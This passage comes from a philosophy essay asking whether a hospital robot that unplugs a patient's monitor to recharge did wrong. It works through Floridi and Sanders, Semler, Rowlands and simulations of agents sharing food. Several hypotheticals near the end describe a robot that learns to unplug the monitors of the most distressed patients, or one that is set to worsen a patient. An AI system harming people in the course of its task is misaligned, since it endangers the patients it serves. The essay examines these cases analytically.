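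None of these positions helps show that the robot did wrong, because having a good of its own would make it at most a candidate moral patient. Taylor's tree also has a good of its own, but it does no wrong when one of its branches falls on a walker.

### Agents without minds

The complaint that the robot should not have taken the socket is about conduct, and some philosophers think that conduct can be good or evil even if the agent has no mind. The best-known argument for this view is by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) describes a kind of moral agent that need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi develops the account, which he calls "mindless morality", in his book.

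It begins with the idea of a level of abstraction, which is a choice of what to observe about a system. A nurse who watches the hospital robot observes where it goes and when. An engineer who connects a laptop to it can also observe its stored values and its code. Floridi and Sanders hold that we cannot say whether something is an agent until we have fixed the level at which we are describing it. At a given level, an agent must have three properties:

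- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a direct response to anything outside it.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes its state.

Floridi illustrates the criteria with things seen through a video camera for 30 seconds. A pendulum is autonomous but not interactive, a postbox is interactive but not autonomous, and a rock is neither. Only a person meets all three. He scores a thermostat as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, but a few pages later he says that a hospital thermostat that monitors patients is neither autonomous nor adaptable. He may be describing them at different levels of abstraction, but neither thermostat is an agent. A thermostat that could regulate its own criteria for operating would be an agent.

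Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961, shows why the level matters. It learns to play noughts and crosses using 304 matchboxes, one for each position it may face. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. When the game ends, the operator removes the beads Menace played if it lost, doubles them if it drew, and quadruples them if it won. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

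Someone who watches Menace play a single game cannot see it adapt, but its adaptation becomes visible over a long tournament, so at that level Menace is an agent. Anyone who opens the boxes and reads the instructions will find that the number of beads changes but the rules never do, so at this third level Menace is not an agent.

Robot B, which learns which sockets restore its charge, is much like Menace. A nurse who watches it for a month sees its habits change, while an engineer sees a fixed learning rule updating stored numbers. Robot B is therefore an agent at the nurse's level but not at the engineer's. The same is true of robot C. Robot A is not an agent at either level, because its responses never change.

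Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He asks us to imagine watching two agents through a security camera in a hospital. Both record a patient's condition, adjust the room's temperature and revise their procedures based on earlier successes and failures. One kills the patient and the other cures her. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but the camera does not show which. Floridi concludes that if we cannot tell them apart, we should count both as moral agents.

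Floridi argues that we can judge an agent's conduct as long as the agent did something that caused good or evil. One could object that the camera doesn't show what matters most, whether the killer meant to kill. Floridi replies that we have no direct access to anyone's intentions, and that we need to know them only later, when we ask whether the agent was responsible.

### A threshold on the ward

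Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function to determine which agents are good and which are evil. The function takes the quantities observed at the chosen level and returns a number. People agree in advance on a tolerance, the highest number they will accept. An agent is good if all its actions keep the number within the tolerance, and evil if any action takes the number above it.

In Floridi's example of a hospital thermostat, the threshold function measures the distance between how well the patients are and how well they should be. For the hospital robot, we could count the minutes each night that its charging leaves a patient's monitor without power, with a tolerance of 1 minute. If robot B charges for a year without affecting any monitor, the value is 0 every night and the robot is good. On the night it takes the bedside socket, the value is 10, which is over the tolerance, and the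 robot is evil because a single violation is enough.

The verdict changes if we make different choices or if someone on the ward acts differently, even though the robot follows the same rules throughout:

| What we measure | Value | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes without a monitor on the worst night | 10 | 1 | Evil |
| The same, with a more lenient hospital | 10 | 15 | Good |
| Average minutes per night over the year | 10 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.03 | 1 | Good |
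| Minutes on the worst night, if a nurse had restored the power after 30 seconds | 0.5 | 1 | Good |

Floridi allows a similar use of averages. He thinks it is more realistic to judge a learning email filter by the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly than to call it bad for a single mistake. He also accepts that people must use ethical judgement to set the tolerance for an artificial agent.

### Whose conduct the threshold measures

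Since people choose the threshold, the verdict may be about them. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. They matter morally because designers and users act through them, and their behaviour reflects those people's intentions, but they have no intentions of their own. On this view, what went wrong on the ward was human conduct carried out through a robot.

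Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, criticise Floridi and Sanders by comparing the user's level of abstraction with the designer's. They imagine a table that controls everything an artificial agent does. They argue that if the agent cannot modify its table, the designer can see that it differs from a human being. In that case, they say, it is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. This would apply to robot A, which Floridi and Sanders also exclude from moral agency. The two sides disagree about systems that seem adaptable to a user but not to a designer, and for these we need a reason to prefer one view to the other.

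Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, denies that any level of abstraction is the natural one. He adds that the level at which Floridi and Sanders identify moral agents is too artificial and too simple to capture morality. Other critics defend the traditional requirements of consciousness, intention and free will, and object that Floridi has replaced them instead of showing that a machine can meet them.

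Floridi gives a partial answer, agreeing that we choose a level of abstraction for a purpose and saying that the purpose is what needs justifying. He also warns against concluding that a system is not a moral agent just because we can trace its behaviour to its designer at some level. By that reasoning, a detailed enough neuroscience might one day show that humans are not moral agents either.

This is a good reason not to treat the most detailed description as the only true one. But a complete account of the porter's brain would have to explain how a remark about a wheelchair could lead him to move his trolley. The critics can therefore accept Floridi's warning and still hold that his three criteria leave out the abilities that distinguish the porter from the robot.

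A verdict can be about the thing being judged even when people set the standard. Officials decide how heavy a large egg must be, but whether a particular egg is too light is a fact about the egg. Such a verdict need not be a moral one.

*Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, an earlier paper by Floridi and Sanders, argues that an action is evil because of the damage it does or could do to its patient, and that agents are evil only derivatively. This makes "evil" a verdict on effects that we trace back to a source. They chose this definition because they want a category between the evil that people do and natural evils such as earthquakes.

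Judgements of conduct don't follow effects so closely. A surgeon may operate faultlessly and still lose the patient. If the porter plugs his heater into the overloaded lead, knowing what else it powers, and the monitor happens to stay on, he has acted wrongly even though the count of dark minutes is zero. A defender could measure the risk to the patient instead, which would count the porter's act as wrong and might not count the surgeon's. With enough adjustments, a threshold might match our judgements of human conduct exactly, but only because we had already worked out which acts were wrong. We would still not know whether a robot that crossed the threshold had done wrong or had only done what would be wrong for a porter.

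### Accountability and censure

Floridi answers that the robot can be accountable without being responsible. An agent is accountable for a good or an evil if it is the source. To be responsible as well, it must have the right intentional states, such as knowing what it is doing. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother, so Floridi considers him accountable for both acts but not responsible for them.

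The terms need some care, since Haksar uses accountability to define moral agents in a much fuller sense. Floridi treats accountability as necessary for responsibility, but he also says that parents may be responsible for how their adult children behave without being accountable for it. He compares engineers to such parents. These statements are consistent only if the parents and engineers are responsible for something else that they are the source of, such as an upbringing or a design.

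Floridi matches the ways people censure one another to ways of dealing with artificial agents. Engineers can monitor and modify an agent (the counterpart of mild social disapproval), move it to a disconnected part of the network (isolation), or delete it without a backup (capital punishment). Antivirus programs already do much the same with infected files, which they repair, quarantine or delete.

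The hospital could do all of this to the robot, but it could also repair, unplug or throw away a leaking kettle. Floridi agrees that re-engineering an agent does not punish it. He also asks whether censure should fall only on the agent that did the harm or on every agent of its type. If all copies of robot A would behave in the same way, he would censure all of them, including those that have harmed nobody. This makes sense as a product recall, but nobody would isolate the porter's twin brother for what the porter did, however alike they were. Copies of robot B might have learned different habits, so the hospital would need to check each one.

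One advantage Floridi claims for his view is that we no longer have to keep searching for a human culprit when something goes badly wrong. Brey (2014) takes machines into account differently, by describing artefacts as "moral factors", meaning parts of a network of people and things that have moral implications. The robot and the overloaded lead could both be moral factors in the patient's danger. This seems to describe the night at least as well as Floridi's view does, without saying that the robot did evil.

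### Rescue dogs and guide dogs

Floridi and Sanders also count some animals as moral agents. Floridi's example is a search-and-rescue dog, which plays a central part in saving a life even though the search is only a game to it. He argues that people wrongly assume moral evaluation is always about responsibility. Good parents, he points out, evaluate their children's actions long before the children are responsible for them.

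In *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, Delon (2024) holds that many agents are not moral agents, and that responsibility can be attributed only to those that are. Dogs in a park may be agents of some sort, and may even play by tacit rules, but he does not count those rules as moral. He can agree with Floridi about everything the rescue dog does and still decline to call it a moral agent, so the example does not settle whether it is one.

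John Sullins compared robots with guide dogs in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006). He thought a good guide dog deserves moral praise, and considered two possible reasons. One is that anything that performs its function well shares in the value of the acts it makes possible. The other, which he considered more contentious, is that a dog has its own wants and well-being, and perhaps a small degree of responsibility.

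If we praise a service dog for how well it functions, a robot could earn the same praise, but so could a white cane. Such praise is a judgement of functioning, and its moral character comes from the person whom the dog or cane helps. If we praise the dog because of its own wants, the praise does not extend to the hospital robot unless the robot wants to change its low charge. Balogh (2019) also rejects the comparison, arguing that a service dog can have a place in a network of moral agents who share responsibility, but a machine cannot.

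The comparison is more useful for showing how much we assume when we praise the dog. A guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic protects her equally well whether it acts out of concern or has only learned to stop at the sound of engines. It seems to be looking after her, and when we admire it for that, we assume that its motive is concern.

### Doing wrong without being responsible

A better argument for separating wrongdoing from responsibility does not rely on machines. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can do what is right or wrong ("deontic" refers to what is required, permitted or forbidden). A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame. Every responsible moral agent is a deontic one, but Semler argues that not every deontic moral agent is a responsible one.

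One of her examples, which she takes from the philosopher Michael McKenna, is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. Lennie has a severe cognitive impairment and unintentionally kills animals and eventually a woman. He knows to some extent that he has done wrong, but he is not responsible. Semler thinks children are also deontic moral agents, as are psychopaths if they know which acts are wrong but cannot fully appreciate why. She leaves open whether some animals belong in this group.

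People say that a fictional child who punches a classmate acts wrongly, although there is nobody to teach. Semler takes this to show that calling a child's act wrong is not just a way of teaching the child. Semler also does not think that such children are just responsible to a small degree, because responsibility comes in degrees but whether an agent's acts can be wrong does not.

Semler also argues from individual cases. If someone coerces a man into stealing a colleague's dog, the man may not be responsible, but he has still done something wrong. Since an act can be wrong even when the agent is not responsible for it, she infers that there could be agents who can do wrong but can never be responsible.

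Someone might object that the theft is wrong only because the man is responsible in general, even if coercion excuses him this time. Semler finds it implausible that doing wrong should depend on a more sophisticated capacity that the agent isn't using, but this sort of dependence is quite common. A witness can refuse to answer a question just by staying silent, but the silence counts as refusal only because the witness is able to answer. Doing wrong might similarly require a general ability to respond to moral reasons. The case of the coerced man is therefore inconclusive, and the argument depends more on the cases of Lennie and the children.

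They are enough to put premise (2) in doubt. Lennie may not be able to examine his reasons as the premise requires, but most people would hesitate to say that he did nothing wrong. Regan would say so, but his view is hard to accept in the case of a ten-year-old who torments a classmate and knows that she shouldn't, even if she couldn't explain why.

The sceptic can still exclude the robots with a weaker premise, which requires an agent to grasp right and wrong but not to have reasons it can examine. Semler holds that a deontic moral agent must be able to act intentionally and must have moral concepts. Even if robot C's plans count as intentions, neither it nor the simpler robots have any concept of a wrong act. Semler says that a malfunctioning computer does "the wrong thing" only in the sense that it fails to do what it is for.

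Robot D is a less obvious case because it stores the sentence "A patient's safety outweighs my convenience". But it would apply any other rule in the same way. A child who has begun to grasp that some things are wrong treats the rule against hitting differently from the rule about which peg her coat goes on. Storing the sentence does not by itself enable robot D to make this distinction.

### Duties that nobody can explain to the robot

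The weaker premise is still open to challenge, because people can break duties they do not know they have. If a porter plugs his heater into a lead and has no way of finding out what else the lead powers, he has arguably done something he ought not to do, although he is not at fault. If a duty can bind someone who does not realise that it applies, it might also bind something that could never realise it.

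The robot could have rolled to another socket, so it meets one common condition on duties, that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Robot C may have compared two sockets and picked the one that put the patient in danger. Someone who holds that an act is wrong whenever a better result was available can say that the robot acted wrongly, if it acted at all, without asking what it understood.

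This is probably the best case for applying a judgement of conduct to the robot. But on this theory, "wrong" means only that another available act would have had better effects. The theory would also make it wrong for a cat with food in its bowl to catch a songbird, if the hunt did more harm than good. A consequentialist may accept that, but the verdict then comes from comparing effects, which the sceptic never objected to. Semler grants that her argument will not persuade a consequentialist who thinks the difference between acting and merely behaving is morally unimportant.

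If duties are supposed to guide conduct, the ignorant porter differs from the robot because the duty can guide him once someone tells him about the monitor. Nobody can tell the robot, although an engineer can change its rules. Floridi suggests that the eight general principles in a professional code for computer scientists, such as avoiding harm and being trustworthy, all make sense for artificial agents and could form part of their specification. But a specification that includes "avoid harm" guides the engineer who reads it, and the machine she builds may conform perfectly to the principle without being guided by it.

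The law sometimes places duties on those who cannot understand them. A baby who inherits a house with tenants may owe tax on the rent. This works because a guardian can understand the duty and pay the tax from the baby's money. A hospital could also assign a duty to the robot and appoint someone to make sure it was fulfilled, but then only the appointed person could follow it.

In one sense, the robot still should not have taken that socket. People say that a parcel ought to have arrived by now, or that nobody ought to die of a curable disease, without telling the parcel or the disease to do anything. "It should not have taken that socket" can likewise mean that the night ought to have gone differently. If we told the porter he should not have used that socket for his heater, we would also be giving him a reason to look for another one.

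## Acting out of concern for others without reflection

We can't give an elephant a reason to help another elephant, any more than we can give the hospital robot a reason to look for another socket, but elephants sometimes help each other anyway. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands (2012) describes a dying matriarch called Eleanor who could no longer stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, carefully helped her to her feet and gently pushed her to get her walking. When Eleanor fell again, Grace cried out, tried and failed to lift her, and stayed beside her for an hour as night fell.

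If a person had done what Grace did, we would call that person compassionate. That is a judgement of motive, and so is the ward's complaint that the robot "cared nothing for the patient". Grace presumably cannot examine her reasons. If her compassion can still be a morally good motive, the sceptic's second premise is false for judgements of motive, even if it is true for blame.

### Moral subjects

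The essay summarises Rowlands's book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, published the same year, which adds a third category to moral agents and moral patients. This is the moral subject, a being that is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations. A moral subject need not be responsible for what it does, because what motivates a being is a separate question from how others may evaluate it. To illustrate the difference, Rowlands imagines that his wife has hypnotised him so that the word "Rosebud" gives him an irresistible desire to mop the floor. The desire motivates him, but he deserves no praise for mopping.

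In animals, the moral considerations would take the form of emotions. Suppose Smith is indignant because he thinks Jones snubbed him. Rowlands calls his indignation mistaken if she didn't snub him, and misplaced if she did but had every right to. The indignation is therefore appropriate only if Jones wronged him, which is a moral claim. Rowlands calls an emotion "morally laden" if some moral claim has to be true for the emotion not to be misplaced. Whoever has the emotion doesn't need to be able to think of that claim. Grace's distress could therefore have moral content, perhaps that Eleanor's suffering is bad, even if Grace has no concept of badness.

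Kantians object that a moral motive is one the agent ought to follow or resist. Since "ought" implies "can", they argue, an animal that cannot question its motives is merely caused to act by them, and none of them are moral.

Rowlands replies with two imaginary characters. Myshkin, named after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, is sad when others suffer and happy when they are happy, and he helps people because of these feelings. But he cannot ask whether he is feeling or doing the right thing. Marlow, named after Joseph Conrad's narrator, can ask, and he almost always gets the answer right. Rowlands supposes that in each situation Marlow independently approves of exactly what Myshkin feels and does. He adds that Myshkin's feelings come from unconscious processing that reliably picks out what matters morally, so Myshkin does not get things right merely by accident. Myshkin then has good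 reasons for what he feels and does, and lacks only Marlow's awareness of them.

Kantians think this awareness gives Marlow control over his motives. But something also determines his answer when he asks whether to act on a motive. If working in a brutal prison can change what a guard wants to do to the prisoners, it can also change what he thinks is acceptable. Marlow would then have no more control over his evaluations than Myshkin has over his feelings. In *Moral Animals?*, a review of the book, Hooley says Rowlands calls the belief that reflection escapes this problem the "myth-of-the-meta".

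Rowlands concludes that a being acts for moral reasons if its emotions respond to features that make a situation good or bad, an ideal judge like Marlow could endorse those responses, and a reliable mechanism produces them.

This argument shows that reflection does not give anyone complete control, but it does not show that reflection makes no difference. The porter can move his trolley in response to a remark about a wheelchair, whereas Myshkin could not take in such an objection. Hooley also thinks that moral agency requires some control, since we might doubt that an addict is responsible even if she understands everything she is doing. He points out that Rowlands himself finds it morally important that his dog, Hugo, can hold back some desires when they conflict with concern for others.

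The kind of control Hugo has does not require reflection. Schrynemakers, in *Animal Morality*, suggests that animals unconsciously select among their motives, and that this gives them the control they need to act morally. She thinks they are not fully responsible because they are not aware of their reasons as reasons, and so lack the self-reflection and understanding that full responsibility requires. But robot C also selects when it is both hot and low on charge, so the difference between Hugo and the robot would have to lie in what they select between. Both of robot C's needs are its own, while one of Hugo's motives is concern for someone else.

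Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, objects that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but do not act for them. Delon argues that if animals do act for moral reasons, it is harder to explain why they are not responsible, and the distinctions needed to explain this may weaken what "acting for moral reasons" means. Both objections mainly concern how much follows from having a good motive. Neither makes it plausible that Myshkin only seems kind. A patient who learned that her nurse had never asked himself whether compassion was appropriate might worry about his judgement, but she would have no reason to doubt that he cared about her.

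### Concern without mindreading

Perhaps Grace must at least understand that Eleanor is suffering. That would require what psychologists call mindreading, the ability to attribute mental states to others. The evidence that animals have this ability is limited and disputed, and comes mostly from great apes and birds of the crow family. If moral motives required mindreading, very few animals could have them.

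Monsó argues in *Morality without mindreading* that they don't, but she does not count every helpful act as moral. Ants, for example, will free a nestmate caught in a snare, but not if it has been anaesthetised. Natural selection may have favoured this behaviour because it benefits the colony, but that doesn't tell us what motivates the ants. The experiment does not rule out that they follow a rule as simple as robot A's.

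The philosopher Florian Cova holds that someone who helps for a good reason must care about the person they help, which involves understanding that the person has interests and valuing those interests for their own sake. Monsó thinks that less is enough. She describes an emotion, minimal moral empathy, that has moral content but does not involve attributing any mental state. A dog might be upset by a child's crying and go to comfort her without any idea of what is happening in her mind. Monsó claims only that at least one kind of moral motive needs no mindreading. The dog could not refrain from doing something for the reason that it would make the child suffer and that making people suffer is wrong.

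This dog is hard to distinguish from one that merely finds the noise unpleasant. A dog that only wanted the noise to stop could also leave the room, so what a helper does when leaving is easy helps tell them apart. The psychologist Daniel Batson tested this in people in the 1980s. His participants watched someone receive what they believed were electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. When leaving was easy, those who felt little empathy tended to leave, while those who felt more tended to help.

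The test makes some of the animal evidence less convincing. IAI's *Can animals be moral* describes a rhesus monkey that refused food for twelve days, nearly starving, because taking it gave another monkey an electric shock. The refusal is impressive, but the monkey was caged and may have been avoiding a sight it found unpleasant, whereas Grace could have walked away at any time during that hour.

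### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to report him. But when two men hunting for runaways ask who is on the raft, Huck tells them that the man with him is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

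Some philosophers treat Huck's lie as a case of sympathy overcoming a badly educated conscience. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves more credit. During their journey he has listened to Jim's hopes and fears and has come to see him as a person like himself, although he would never put it that way. Helping Jim is right because Jim is a person, so Huck does the right thing for the right reason, even though he believes it is wrong. A boy who told the same lie because he enjoyed fooling adults would not deserve this credit.

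Huck can examine his reasons, so his case doesn't refute premise (2). It shows that someone can act on a good motive without relying on their moral judgement, but not that a creature incapable of moral judgement can have such a motive.

Such a creature would also be limited in what it could respond to. Slavery would wrong Jim even when he felt cheerful. Huck can respond to that because he has some idea of what it is to be a person, to be free and to be loyal to a friend. A dog on the raft might respond to Jim's crying, but probably not to the injustice of his being someone's property. Arpaly herself doubts that animals can track things like respect for persons.

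She holds that the quality of a motive depends on what the agent responds to, not on what the agent believes about its rightness, and this part of her view carries over. Grace may respond to Eleanor's distress, which is part of what makes helping Eleanor good, and she may not need the concept of a good act to do so.

### Two agents and one supply of food

Whether a homeostatic system could have a motive like Grace's depends partly on what homeostatic control can produce. Yoshida and Man based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, while the other, the partner, has none and can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, the possessor can eat the food or pass it to the partner, and the agent that gets the food then has high energy. An agent with high energy that gets no food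 has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, and one with low energy stays low until it gets food. A run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

As in other homeostatic learners, the reward is proportional to the fall in drive. Here the drive comes from a formula that assigns each energy state s a desirability P(s):

D = −ln P(s)

The desirability is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, so the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The drive of a coupled possessor also includes half of its partner's drive:

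D = D possessor + 0.5 × D partner

The table gives the average amount by which the drive will exceed its minimum at the next step, worked out from these figures.

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Uncoupled, if it eats | Uncoupled, if it passes | Coupled, if it eats | Coupled, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| High | Low | 0 | 0.29 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
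| Low | High | 0 | 2.94 | 0.15 | 2.94 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 2.94 |

For an uncoupled possessor, eating is always better. If its energy is high, passing the food risks a drop, and if its energy is low, passing leaves it low. This holds for any nonzero chance of a drop. For a coupled possessor, passing is better only when its own energy is high and its partner's is low.

Yoshida and Man trained possessors under four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In the first, the possessor had no link to its partner. In the second, it could see the partner's energy, but this did not affect its drive. In the third, its drive was coupled to the partner's, but it could not see the partner's energy. In the fourth, its drive was coupled and it could see the partner's energy. Possessors learned to share only in the two conditions with coupling. Those that could not see the partner's energy passed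 food very often, as a precaution. Those that could see it were more likely to pass food when it was low.

The results were similar in two more complex worlds. In the first, the row of five positions, the possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to a partner stuck at the other. In the second, both agents could move around a field and feed each other. In one run, an agent found its partner immobile from lack of energy and brought it food, which got the partner moving again.

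In these tests, the simulation gave the possessor its partner's energy level directly as an input. Animals usually have to infer another animal's state from its face and behaviour, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent a visible "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy level. Both agents produced expressions in the same way, so the possessor learned to infer its own energy level from its own expressions, then used the same method to infer its partner's.

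In the row of five positions, pairs lasted about 350 steps on average when the possessor could only read the partner's state, about 2,150 with coupling alone, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both reading and coupling. The difference between the last two conditions may be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap. Energy fell by 0.003 per step, and a run ended when either agent was 1 unit below its set point, so a partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps. Possessors that could only read their partners' need therefore seem to have done almost nothing about it, just as robot C would do nothing about a monitor that it predicted would go dark.

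In the same world, coupled possessors that had never learned to read expressions, and so converted them into energy levels more or less at random, still kept their partners alive for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and cannot fully explain it. It suggests that an agent can help its partner a lot without accurately tracking the partner's needs.

The experiments use toy worlds with two agents and at most a handful of actions. The designers built in the coupling between drives and chose its weight, so the experiments show what the coupling does but not how an agent could acquire it. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) call the coupling term "hypothetical" and infer that helpful behaviour requires some motivation beyond the agent's own homeostasis.

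### Whether self-maintenance could lead to care

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make the more ambitious claim that agents could come to care for one another without any built-in link. They argue for this without running an experiment. They start with an agent that can be damaged and die. To survive long in an unpredictable world, it needs to keep many futures open and retain some control over which one it gets. Other agents can open or close off those futures, for instance by sharing resources or competing for them, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to protect others' ability to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent's control over its own body is also imperfect, so the boundary between itself and a reliable partner may blur, and it may begin to maintain both.

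The food-sharing results that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite as support count at least as much against their view. In the field, each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that left it immobile until its partner fed it, yet uncoupled agents did not learn to share. If mutual dependence were enough to produce care, they should have.

The test was unfair, though, because the agents discounted the future by 1 per cent per step, so a reward 2,000 steps ahead was worth about two billionths of an immediate one. They had almost no reason to keep a partner alive in case of an accident that might be thousands of steps away.

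Christov-Moore and colleagues also mention a simulation of an agent and a pet, in which the agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that the pet could move around more. The agent's objective was to keep its future as varied as possible, not to help, but the pet's states seem to have counted towards that variety. If so, this looks like coupling achieved in a different way.

A better test would use agents whose drives concern only their own bodies, in a world where each needs the other alive and both look far enough ahead to take this into account. If they learned to feed each other, helping would not require built-in coupling. If they still let each other starve, the case that helping requires coupling would be much stronger.

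The experimenters could then permanently disable one agent, so that it could never return the help, and let the other continue learning. A coupled agent should keep feeding its partner, while an agent that helped only in case it needed help later should eventually stop, though habit might keep it going for a while. If the feeding never stopped, that would be some evidence that the agent had come to maintain its partner along with itself. The difference matters for judging motive, because an agent that helps only as insurance resembles the nephew who visits his sick aunt for her money.

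### Whose need the agent serves

A sceptic can object that even the coupled agent helps only itself, because it acts to reduce its own drive, and the partner's hunger is just one of the things that raise that drive. People have long made the same objection about human kindness. In a well-known story, Abraham Lincoln argued on a coach journey that all good deeds are selfish, then stopped the coach to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion asked how that was selfish, Lincoln said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them.

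The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that Lincoln would not have been troubled unless he already cared about the piglets. A desire can be mine, and satisfying it can bring me relief, without the desire being about me. Where a motive comes from also doesn't determine what it is about. Parents' love for their children probably evolved because it helped spread their genes, but they love the children themselves. Similarly, rewarding an agent for reducing its own drive might give it a motive that is about its partner.

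Whether the agent acts out of concern for its partner depends on what it would do if it could relieve its own drive without helping. Suppose a coupled possessor had a button that permanently changed the weight on its partner's drive from 0.5 to 0. When the partner was hungry, pressing the button would lower the possessor's drive slightly more than passing the food would, and the possessor would have to press it only once. Agents that learn as Yoshida and Man's do would probably come to press it after a few tries. Yoshida and Man's agents had no such button and could relieve the part of their drive that came from the partner only by feeding the partner, so their behaviour cannot show whether they were seeking to relieve their drive or to help.

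Whether an agent that plans would press the button depends on its design. One kind of planner predicts how strong its drive will be after each plan and chooses the plan that makes it weakest. It would press the button. Another kind predicts what the world will be like after each plan and evaluates that world by its present drive, in which the partner still counts. It would not press the button, because it would foresee that its partner would be hungry. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that stopped them worrying about a sick child by making them stop caring about her. Feinberg's reply applies well to the second planner, which turns down relief that would leave its partner hungry, but not to the first.

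In the simplest world, the possessors that had coupling but could not see the partner's energy raise a separate problem. Their drive shaped what they learned, but once trained they had no information about how the partner was doing. They would presumably have kept passing food if someone had removed the partner, much as the goose keeps pulling when the egg has gone. They fail the first of Rowlands's conditions because nothing in them responds to the partner's need. The possessors that could see the partner's energy come closer to meeting that condition.

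### The sympathetic man

Kant raised a different doubt, which applies even to unselfish kindness. In the *Groundwork*, he describes people who are so sympathetic by nature that they enjoy making others happy, with no motive of vanity or gain. He thinks their kind acts deserve praise and encouragement but have no moral worth. He then imagines such a man after grief has made him indifferent to other people's troubles, when he still helps them from duty. According to Kant, the man's help has moral worth only then.

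Kant objects that sympathy leads to the right act only in favourable circumstances. The philosopher Barbara Herman imagines someone who sees a person struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night. A sympathetic passer-by may want to help without wondering whether the person is stealing a painting. Someone who helps from duty has a reason to wonder, because they want to do what is right.

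David Hume took the opposite view. He argued that an act is virtuous because of the motive behind it, so there must be good motives, such as kindness, that do not depend on the thought that the act is virtuous. Michael Stocker illustrated this view in 1976. In his example, you are recovering in hospital, bored and lonely, and a friend comes to visit. You are delighted until you realise that he came only because he thought it was his duty. Most people would prefer a visitor who wanted to see them.

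Kantians can accept this and say that duty should stay in the background. The ideal friend visits out of affection but would change his plans if visiting were wrong. This seems right, and it suggests that reflection can act as a check on kindness without replacing it. Grace's compassion, like Myshkin's, lacks this check, but it may still be good in the way Hume had in mind. But according to Philosophy Talk's *The Moral Lives of Animals*, Hume thought that animals could be moral only in a rudimentary sense, because developing some virtues takes reason.

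Even Kant's view allows us to judge the sympathetic man's motives. Saying that he deserves encouragement ranks him above the nephew, even if both men bring their aunt the same grapes. We can therefore judge a motive favourably without crediting the agent with moral worth in Kant's sense.

### A robot coupled to its patients

Suppose that engineers couple the hospital robot to the patient by the bedside socket:

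D = D robot + w × D patient

Here w is the weight the engineers give to the patient's deviation from healthy breathing. If the robot charges at that socket, its own deviation will fall from 6 to 0, but without the monitor the patient's will rise from 0 to 10. With a weight of 0.5, the total drive falls from 6 to 5, so the robot uses the socket. With a weight of 0.7, the total rises to 7, so the robot stays away. Whether coupling protects the patient therefore depends on the weight the engineers choose.

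How the robot receives the information also matters. Suppose the patient's breathing reaches the robot only through the monitor, and the program treats a missing signal as no deviation. If he is already struggling, with a deviation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, unplugging the monitor lowers the robot's drive by 2. A coupled robot B that unplugged a monitor by accident could learn to unplug the monitors of the most distressed patients. It would be doing what Batson's less sympathetic participants did when they left the room.

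A coupled robot C that used its present drive to evaluate the patient's future states would predict that he could get worse with nobody watching. With a high enough weight, it would instead keep the monitor on and fetch a nurse. It might seem to meet all three of Rowlands's conditions, since it responds reliably to something that really is bad and Marlow would approve of what it did that night.

A robot that acts to keep a patient's breathing regular might do things he would not approve of. After surgery, for example, he may have to take painful deep breaths to clear his lungs, and the robot might try to stop the physiotherapist because his breathing had become irregular. No one could explain to the robot that he had agreed to the exercises. The more often such cases arose, the less plausible it would be that the robot was responding to what was good or bad for him rather than to a measurement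 that usually correlates with it.

The robot may also lack anything that could be called an emotion. Rowlands argues that Myshkin does not need to be aware of his reasons, but Myshkin still feels compassion, and perhaps Grace does too. If compassion has to be felt, a robot without feelings is at most a good imitation of a moral subject. But if it only requires a state that is directed at another's need and leads to help, the coupled robot C may be a rudimentary moral subject, and we could judge its motives even though it cannot judge them itself.

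The original robots, whose drives concern only their own charge and temperature, are easier to classify. They did not care about the patient, but the same is true of the extension lead. When we say this of the porter who warms his feet and ignores the monitor, we mean that he was capable of concern and showed none. The robots were incapable of concern, so it is accurate to say that they did not care, but this does not make them indifferent in the way the porter was.

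For the coupled robot C, the engineers could make the weight negative. The robot would then lower its drive by making the patient worse, and might cross the ward to unplug his monitor even when its own battery is full. Many people would want to call that malicious, and Rowlands includes malice among the emotions that could move an animal. The two robots would differ only in the sign of that weight, so anyone who calls this one malicious should be prepared to call the original robot kind.

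## Responsibility and blame

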